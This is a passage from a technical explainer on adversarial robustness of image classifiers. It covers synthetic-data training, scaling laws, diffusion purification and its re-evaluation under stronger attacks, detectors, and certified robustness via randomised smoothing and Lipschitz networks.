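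Generated images might replace some of the extra real ones. Rebuffi and colleagues used a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing random noise step by step. They trained it only on the CIFAR-10 training images. Adding its images to the classifier's training data raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%, about three-quarters of the gain from extra real images on the same leaderboard. Adding CutMix brought it to 64.20%.

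A generator can improve a classifier even when both learn from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. It adds no information about the world, but it fills the space between the photographs with plausible new ones. It also prevents the classifier from memorising its training images. Training for 200 epochs on the original photographs uses each one 200 times, or ten million presentations in all, whereas a generator can supply ten million different images that are each used once.

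Later in 2021, Sven Gowal's team used 100 million synthetic images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, slightly above the 65.87% of the same design trained with extra real images, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.74% against 91.10%. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used newer diffusion models in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Their WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million images, compared with 63.38% for the same design with Gowal's 100 million. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% with 50 million images.

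Changing the network's design added little to the gain. In 2023, ShengYun Peng and colleagues modified the WideResNet-70-16 and gained only 0.38 points with the same number of synthetic images.

### Separating data from size

The rise from 59.53% to 73.71% took five steps, and in three of them the network stayed the same.

| What changed | Network | Extra images | Robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
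| Starting point (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% | |
| Retuned training (2020) | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 62.76% | 3.2 |
| Synthetic images (2021) | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 63.38% | 0.6 |
| Better generator (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 67.31% | 3.9 |
| Larger network, more images (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% | 3.4 |
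| Larger network, more images (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% | 3.0 |

The last two steps mix size with data. Other entries on RobustBench help to divide them, because the same team trained several networks on the same kind and number of images:

| Extra images | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (2020) | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
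| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |

Going from the WideResNet-28-10 to the 70-16 adds 2.7 to 3.5 points in every row. That would account for most or all of the 3.4-point gain in the first 2023 comparison that changed both model size and the number of images, so the increase from 20 to 50 million images would have added little. Increasing model size further helped less. A WideResNet-106-16 with a million synthetic images reached 64.58%, only 0.4 points above the 70-16. Within each column, a hundred times as many synthetic images added 1.8 to 2.7 points, although the rows also differ in augmentation.

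Better images therefore gave a larger gain than either a hundredfold increase in their number or a sevenfold increase in the size of the network. But the 3.9-point gain from a better generator comes from comparing two papers whose training settings also differed. The settings may not matter much, since three teams each used their own method to train a WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images and reached 60.73%, 60.97% and 61.04%.

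Training time is another possible confound, since networks given more images usually train for longer. Longer training alone does not seem to help. When Gowal and colleagues doubled the number of epochs from 200 to 400 without extra images, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 50.16%. With extra images, it rose from 57.37% to 58.41%. Because the benefit of more computation depends on the data, the leaderboard alone is not enough to work out how much of each a given improvement needed.

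### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied model size, the amount of synthetic data and its quality in one set of experiments. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of seven different qualities. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65. The worst, at 35.54, was a good diffusion model stopped after only five steps. Nearly all of the training runs used each image once.

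The formula that they fitted to the results is a fuller version of the one given earlier, with two terms that depend on image quality:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

with A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. Worse images raise the last term, which no amount of data or computation can reduce. They also shrink the middle term, so there is less to gain from generating more of them. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

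$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L .$$

These constants make it possible to estimate what still holds back the 73.71% model. It has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images during training (300 million different ones, about two-thirds of them twice). With an FID of 1.65 the formula predicts a loss of about 0.695 and an accuracy of about 74%, close to the real figure. The loss divides as follows:

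| Source of the loss | Loss | Accuracy it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 | 4.4 points |
| Limited number of images | 0.075 | 5.6 points |
| Imperfect images | 0.081 | 6.1 points |
| What remains without any of these limits | 0.480 | – |

Image quality is the largest of the three, in line with the comparison between generators on the leaderboard. It also limits what is achievable in the near future. With unlimited parameters and images from the best generator in the study, the formula gives about 84%, and reaching the plateau near 90% requires synthetic images that match real ones perfectly.

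Progress by scaling is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so doing both takes about 370 times as much compute, for a gain of about five points.

### The 2023 leader was too large

For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network means fewer training images. Minimising the formula under that constraint gives the best split. When image quality is good, network size (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at nearly the same rate, as computation to the powers 0.48 and 0.52 respectively. With the worst generator, more of the computation should go to network size, because extra images help less.

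By this standard the 2023 leader, with 267 million parameters, was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million parameters, using the same total computation. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 percentage points above the leader. They also matched the leader's robust accuracy with 20% less training computation. Another of their networks, trained without any real photographs, still reached 71.7%.

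The result suggests that network size mattered less than the leaderboard implied. The largest networks held the record from 2020 to 2023, but a network less than a third as large did better with enough good images. Smaller networks also need less computation to run. According to the formula, a network half the optimal size can match the same result if it is trained for longer, which takes only about 10% more computation.

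The 90% plateau is an estimate for WideResNets trained with one kind of adversarial training, and a better method could have a different limit. The formula fits well and predicted the losses of networks trained with two generators that were not used in the fitting. But 90% is far outside the range of the experiments, so the estimate depends on the shape of the formula. An alternative formula, which also describes the runs with the worst images, puts the remaining loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same conversion turns into 87%. The conversion is a straight line fitted to networks that all scored well below 80%, and it may not hold at higher scores.

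### Should a defence aim for 100%?

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked images invalid because people could no longer recognise the labelled class. These images give a separate reason to expect a limit. They all lie within the 8/255 bound, which does not depend on the classifier, so an attacker could reuse them against a future classifier. If that classifier labelled images exactly as people do, it would also fail to recognise the labelled class.

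The resulting limit depends on which invalid images one counts. About 280 of them fooled most of the people in the same way as the network. A classifier with human-like judgement would get these wrong, which limits its accuracy to about 97%. The other 440 or so were mostly ambiguous, with no clear object. If the classifier failed on those too, its limit would be 92.7%. The true limit could be lower still, because an attack designed to fool people would probably find more such images.

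A score of 100% would therefore be a bad sign, because a classifier could reach it only by labelling a clear picture of a dog "horse" whenever the picture had been made by altering one of a horse. Adversarial training may already push networks towards this mistake. When Bartoldson and colleagues ran the ten-step attack used in training on a test image of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Training on such images would teach a network to label them as horses. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that attacks should be limited to changes that leave the labelled object recognisable, though nobody has an easy way to check this for every image.

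Invalid images account for 7.3 of the 26.3 points between the record and a perfect score. The other 19 points come from images that people can still recognise but the best network cannot.

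## Does cleaning the input at test time protect a classifier?

Purification uses a second model to try to remove any adversarial perturbation from an image before it reaches the classifier. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier can be an ordinary one with high clean accuracy. The best-known purifiers use diffusion models, the image generators that also supply synthetic training data. They outperformed adversarial training in early tests on CIFAR-10, but stronger attacks later reduced the first purifier of this kind to within about three points of the 2018 baseline.

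### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier that starts from the attacked image instead.

1. Add random noise to the image, up to a chosen level.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that level, removing the noise step by step.
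3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step turns the attacked image x + δ into

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;g ,$$

where g is standard normal noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a common schedule of 1,000 noising steps and stopped after 30 to 300 of them. On the 0–255 colour scale, the schedule has roughly these effects:

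| Noising steps | Image contrast multiplied by | Standard deviation of the noise | A change of 8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 14 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 41 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 99 | 5.0 |

After 100 steps, the noise on a typical colour value is about five times the largest change an attacker can make under a bound of 8/255. Nie and colleagues prove that each addition of noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, as measured by KL divergence. The diffusion model then rebuilds a plausible picture from the noised image.

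The proof does not show that the difference is gone when the noising stops. The noise on each colour value is independent, while the attacker has chosen all 3,072 changes to work together. If every value moves by 8, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 8 × √3072, or about 443, and after 100 steps it is still 420 long. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 41. The perturbation is therefore still about ten times the standard deviation of the noise, and the defence works only if the diffusion model does not keep it as part of the picture.

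More noise hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the image. If too little remains, the diffusion model may fill the gaps with a different object. As Lee and Kim raised the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first. Nie and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. It is smallest with no purification because it includes the damage noise does to the image but not the benefit of hiding the perturbation.

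Purification is attractive because it does not depend on the type of perturbation. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list a WideResNet-70-16 adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks that kept 70.72% accuracy under those attacks, but only 28.98% under ℓ2 attacks and 8.48% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. The purifier DiffPure scored 42.20%, 60.80% and 44.30% respectively. For their own purifier, which takes about 0.2 seconds per image, they claim 58.4% under ℓ∞ attacks.

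### Why the first scores were too high

According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's originally reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 70.64%. The best RobustBench entry at the time had 66.56%. Nie and colleagues claimed that DiffPure improved on adversarial training by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet.

Nie and colleagues knew that a fair test needed gradients through the whole purifier. Software normally computes these by storing the intermediate results of every step, but the reverse process passes the image through a large network dozens of times, so the memory runs out. They instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs very little memory. The result is exact in theory, but a numerical solver only approximates the equations, and its errors can leave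 the attacker with a poor gradient.

Designers of earlier purifiers mostly used an even easier test, BPDA, which treats the purifier on the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of general-purpose attacks on diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

Lee and Kim differentiated through the purifier directly. Where memory was too small, they computed gradients on a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They ran PGD for 200 steps, with EOT over 20 random runs at each step. These are their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images at a bound of 8/255:

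| Purifier | Earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under it | Accuracy with direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD and EOT with adjoint gradients | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier of a similar kind | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |

GDMP, which steers the reverse process towards the input so that the picture keeps its content, lost the most. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) explains that this steering also restores the perturbation, because the input is the attacked image.

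AutoAttack was a poor test for these defences. Even with good gradients, it left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. This is probably because APGD halves its step size when the loss stops rising, and a random purifier can make the loss appear to stop rising when it has not. Under the ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the gap was only about two points.

*ADBM* (2024) used a stronger attack that computed full gradients and averaged over many random samples. This attack lowered DiffPure's score with a WideResNet-70-16 to 45.83%, compared with 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method and 71.29% originally.

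With a WideResNet-28-10 as its classifier, DiffPure has a robust accuracy of at most 46.84%. The adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04%, and by 2023 an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had reached 67.31%. DiffPure's clean accuracy of about 90% is better than the 2018 model's 87.14%, but the gain is small given that DiffPure runs a diffusion model on every image.

### Randomness and repeated attempts

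Much of the remaining robustness may come from the purifier's randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker advance knowledge of the random noise that the purifier will draw. The purifier then behaves like a fixed function, and the paper concludes that the purifier cannot remove adversarial perturbations. No real attacker would have this knowledge, so the result is more useful for explaining how the defence works than for measuring its robustness. It suggests that these purifiers resist attacks mainly because the noise keeps changing the direction in which an attack would work.

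A random defence can also get an inflated score when testers purify each attacked image only once. Suppose that the defended classifier errs on an attacked image with probability 0.2 each time it receives the image. A test with one purified copy per image reports 80% robust accuracy. An attacker who may submit the same image n times succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-0.2)^n ,$$

which is 0.49 for three tries and 0.89 for ten. Against an attacker with ten tries, the defence is right only 11% of the time.

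A classifier that always fails on a fifth of the images and never on the rest would also have a one-copy score of 80%, but repeated attempts against it would gain nothing. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to purify each image many times. The difference matters more when an attacker can keep trying, as with getting a banned picture past an upload filter, than when they may get only one chance, as with holding up a sign to a passing camera.

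A defender can purify several copies of the input and take a majority vote. With two classes and 11 independent copies, each misclassified with probability 0.2, the majority is wrong 1.2% of the time, and an attacker who tries ten times has only an 11% chance of success. However, the vote takes 11 times as much computation, and it raises the error rate once an attack fools most copies. If each copy is misclassified with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

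In *DiffBreak* (2025), Andre Kassis and colleagues criticise evaluations that score a single purified copy or use faulty gradients, and propose an attack that uses low-frequency perturbations. These smooth changes over large areas of the picture are hard for a diffusion model to separate from natural variation. In *TARO* (2026), Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 0.0%.

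That zero does not supersede the 46.84%, because it was measured under a different threat model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that DiffBreak limits perceptual distance, a measure of how different the image looks, and sets no ℓ∞ bound. The test also used only 64 images in each of three trials. The result still counts against a defence whose main claimed advantage is that it works against any kind of perturbation.

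### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

TARO, the purifier of Wesego and Rooshenas, improves the image by repeated small corrections. In each round it adds a small and a large amount of noise to separate copies of the current image, then denoises both. The copy with less noise gives a fine version u_f, which keeps detail but also more of the perturbation. The other gives a coarse version u_c, which loses some of both. TARO then moves the image towards the target

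$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c).$$

With γ = 1, the target is the fine version, and larger values exaggerate the detail that distinguishes it from the coarse version. In one set of tests, robust accuracy fell from 87.04% with γ = 1.5 to 55.79% with γ = 3.

The headline result on CIFAR-10 is 88.27% robust accuracy with 93.41% clean accuracy. This would beat the adversarial training record by more than 14 points and come close to the 90.46% that Bartoldson's team estimated for people. The attack used to measure it ran for only 20 steps and approximated the gradient using a single step of the purifier. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the purifier's full sequence of steps using AutoAttack with EOT, accuracy fell to 71.09%. That test used 128 images, so its standard error is about four points.

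A variant called TARO-2-AA adds a model that has learned what adversarial perturbations usually look like. It kept 87.50% accuracy under the same full-sequence attack. This is the most impressive result claimed for any recent purifier, but I would not call it established, because Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT against diffusion purifiers, and the paper's PGD tests use the approximate gradient.

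Wesego and Rooshenas themselves show how badly an incomplete gradient can mislead. CLIPure, a purifier from 2025, also cleans each image by running an optimisation procedure. One step of such a procedure, and its derivative, are

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\,\nabla G(z_k),\qquad \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}=I-\eta\,\nabla^2 G(z_k),$$

where G is the quantity that the purifier minimises and η is its step size. By default, the software library PyTorch treats ∇G as a constant here, which drops the second term of the derivative. Suppose that each step halves any change in one direction and leaves changes in another direction alone. After five steps only 3% of the first change survives, but an attacker with the incomplete derivative treats both directions as equally useful. With the full derivative, CLIPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 91.1% to 0.0%.

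NADD, a purifier by Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, it guides the early steps of the reverse process towards a point a short random distance from the input. The guidance stops before the end because continuing it would rebuild the perturbation and reduce robust accuracy almost to zero. NADD takes about one second per ImageNet image on a high-end GPU, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's earlier eight-pass purifier.

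| Purifier | Test | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARO-2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD and EOT, approximate gradient | 88.27% |
| TARO-2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack and EOT, full gradient | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack and EOT, full gradient | 87.50% |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack and EOT, full gradient | 71.09% |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD and EOT, full gradient | 59.52% |

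The lower NADD figure, 59.52%, is the one to use, and it is below the 63.38% that an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had reached by 2021. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work, so even the lower figure was measured only against general attacks. An obvious target for a tailored attack is the correction step, which feeds the attacked image back into the purifier.

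They also claim a record of 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, against 42.15% for the purifier of Lee and Kim. That comparison may be unfair, because *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 42.15% as a result under PGD. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored almost 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so its two-point lead on ImageNet could easily disappear if both methods faced the same attack.

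An attacker may not need access to the purifier. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples against one diffusion purifier and tried them on others, including filters, compression and several diffusion methods. At a bound of 4/255, the examples fooled the defended classifier 80.4% of the time on average. The classifier was the same throughout, which helps the attacker, and some of the purifiers were simple filters. The result still counts against defences that switch between purifiers at random so that the attacker can't know which one to target.

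### Are realistic reconstructions harder to attack?

Lossy compression discards detail that people hardly notice, which might include an adversarial perturbation. Researchers proposed JPEG compression as a defence nearly a decade ago, and attackers defeated it by building a differentiable version of JPEG. Newer compression models use neural networks, and some generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what they discard. Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes an attack harder.

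They give two reasons. Realistic output resembles the photographs the classifier trained on, whereas compression artefacts can confuse it even without an attack. The invented detail may also hide what is left of the perturbation.

Their cleanest evidence comes from CRDR, a compression model with an adjustable level of realism. They placed it in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked 5,000 ImageNet pictures with PGD at 4/255, using gradients through the whole system:

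| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism also raises clean accuracy, which accounts for some of the difference. But the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, while the other version keeps only 17%. Realism therefore also seems to help against the attack.

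Gradient masking does not appear to explain the gap. Accuracy for the realistic version fell to 1.30% when the bound rose to 16/255, as it should if the attack works. At 4/255, replacing the compression model's gradients with those of a network trained to imitate it weakened the attack. The loss surface was about equally rough at both levels of realism, but roughly six times as rough as for the classifier alone, so some masking probably affects both.

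Hyperprior, a compression model without added realism, seriously masks gradients. Under white-box PGD at 4/255, the classifier it protected kept 78.84% accuracy, essentially its clean accuracy. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers made no real difference to the attack, so those gradients had carried no useful information. When the attack used gradients from an imitation network instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

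Realism makes attacks harder, but 19% accuracy at half the CIFAR-10 bound is little protection. An attacker can still succeed by steering the purifier towards a realistic picture of another class. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

In the same study, CRDR scored 35.88% on ImageNet after ten PGD steps, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier, both of which are diffusion purifiers. CRDR's score roughly halved when the attack ran longer. Diffusion purifiers are much harder to test at that length, since one needs over an hour for 100 images that CRDR handles in 1.5 seconds. Some of their lead may therefore reflect the amount of computation needed to attack them. In a small test at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced the score of Lee and Kim's purifier to about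 20%.

### Other defences that adapt at test time

Purification belongs to a wider group called adaptive test-time defences, which run extra computation on each input to adjust either the input or the network. In 2022 Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal and others re-tested a range of these defences. None clearly improved on the fixed network it was built on, and some weakened that network while making it slower.

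Lee and Kim found the same pattern in two defences. DISCO, which rebuilds the image from learned local features, had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA and 0% when they attacked it with direct gradients. The stable neural ODE defence, which had already lost several points on RobustBench, appeared to raise its network's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when attacked with adjoint gradients. Direct gradients reduced its accuracy to 49.28%, so adding the defence had made the network less robust.

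These results do not rule out a useful test-time defence, but the defended network should be more robust than the network alone when the attacker can differentiate through the whole system, including the defence.

### Rejecting attacked images instead of cleaning them

Detectors have done no better than purifiers under adaptive attacks, although their task seems easier because they only have to flag a suspicious input and can then reject it. Tramèr's and Zimmermann's teams defeated two detectors between them with such attacks.

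In 2022 Florian Tramèr gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that a classifier with a detector is robust on an image x at a bound of ε. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on x at a bound of ε/2:

1. Take the possibly attacked image x′, which lies within ε/2 of x.
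2. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted that image, its label must be correct.

The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 of it. If an attacked image lies within ε of a clean image x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector rejects the attacked image unless the classifier labels it correctly too.

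Neither construction is practical. On CIFAR-10 with ε/2 = 4/255, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. An efficient detector might therefore exist even where no efficient classifier of matching robustness does. The argument does rule out a detector that needs much less information about the images than a robust classifier would.

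It also allows a quick check of published claims. A detector with 99% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with at least 99% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the record-holding adversarially trained classifier gets only 93.68% of unaltered images right. Tramèr applied this check to a series of detector papers and found that most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built.

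## How much robustness can be proved?

A certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one image, that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the classifier's answer. An attack tries some perturbations and leaves the rest untested. A certificate covers all of them, including those that no attacker has thought of yet, so a stronger attack cannot lower a certified accuracy unless it breaks the limits of the threat model. For any one classifier and bound,

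$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a network confidently labels a cat "dog", a certificate only guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly and the label is proved stable.

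How robust a classifier is and how easily its robustness can be proved are separate questions. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the ℓ2 distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so the proof takes one line, but the distance may be tiny. A large adversarially trained network may be hard to fool, yet there may be no practical way to prove it. Exact proofs take too long for large networks, so researchers take a vote over noisy copies of the image, limit how much a network can amplify a change to its input, or track ranges of values through the network.

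### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, many times over, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. If f gives the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g's answer is the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

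$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would suffer most from an attack. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Of all the base classifiers that call 90% of the original cloud "dog", the one that loses the most votes is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the shift. After the shift it still answers "dog" with probability

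$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, the vote share for "dog" falls from 90% to 81% for a shift of 0.2, to 68% for 0.4 and to 50% for 0.64, where "dog" loses its majority. Every other base classifier with the same initial vote shares does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any f, however large, and doesn't require analysing the inside of the network. It is also tight, because for any longer perturbation some base classifier with those vote shares would change its answer.

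The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, compared with a certified radius of 0.64.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a statistical test.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
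3. From the count, compute a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

When σ is 0.5 and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "dog", the lower limit is 0.900 and the radius is 0.64. With the same share of votes from only 1,000 copies, the lower limit drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 1.9, so each noise level has a maximum radius. More noise raises that maximum but makes the images harder to classify.

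Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that this rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that greater confidence would take many more noisy copies. But greater confidence often reduces the radius only slightly, even without more copies. In the example, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius from 0.641 to 0.637 with the same 100,000 copies.

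Computation is the more serious drawback. In the tests of Cohen and colleagues, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions deliberately, because the guarantee covers only wrong answers. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains.

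### Better base classifiers

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so most later gains came from replacing f. Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues instead trained f on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. To make these examples, they averaged f's predictions over several noisy copies of each image and ran PGD on the average, much as an attacker does with EOT.

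In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others got a larger improvement without training anything. They passed each noisy copy through a pretrained diffusion model, which removed the noise in a single step, and gave the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The two models together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies to them. Diffusion purifiers clean images in a similar way, but they offer no such proof. These are certified accuracies on ImageNet:

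| Base classifier | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% |
| Trained on adversarial examples (2019) | 56% | 45% |
| Diffusion denoiser and pretrained classifier (2022) | 71% | 54% |

A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one colour value across its whole range, or 100 values by about 25 levels each. At a radius of 3.0, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images. Their ImageNet figures come from 500 images, so the standard error is about two percentage points, much smaller than the gains in the table.

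The 2022 method increased the computation needed for certification. Every noisy copy has to go through a diffusion model with about 550 million parameters and a classifier with about 300 million, whereas a ResNet-50 has about 26 million. A certificate still needs thousands of copies or more. According to Hu and colleagues, this amount of computation has limited most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer.

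### Limiting how far a network can stretch a change

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

Let F(x) be a network's list of class scores, with class y on top. The lead of y over class j is F_y − F_j. To change this lead as much as possible for a given movement of the scores, one lowers F_y and raises F_j by equal amounts. If the scores move a total distance s, each of the two changes by s/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 s. Since s is at most L‖δ‖, the answer cannot change while √2 L‖δ‖ is smaller than the lead over the nearest rival. The certified radius is

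$$R=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With L = 1 and top scores of 1.9 and 1.5, the radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. The proof uses only the scores from one ordinary pass through the network. It involves no noise or voting, so there is no chance of a false certificate from sampling.

The hard part is knowing L. Most ordinary networks have a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers are an exception), and multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit on it. But ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a limit of 58, which makes the certified radius 58 times smaller than it would be with L = 1. The product can also be much larger than the true constant. If one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite, together they change nothing. Their true combined constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4.

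Most designers avoid this problem by building networks from layers whose constant is 1. They use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector with little or no change to its length. One such layer cannot stretch what another has shrunk, so the product of the layers' constants stays close to the network's true constant. The limit also prevents a network from inflating its leads by multiplying all of its scores by a large number, so training has to move the decision boundary away from the images to get large radii.

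Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily since 2021. The usual test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, and 108/255 is about 0.42. The figures come from the comparison by Hu and colleagues:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
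| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
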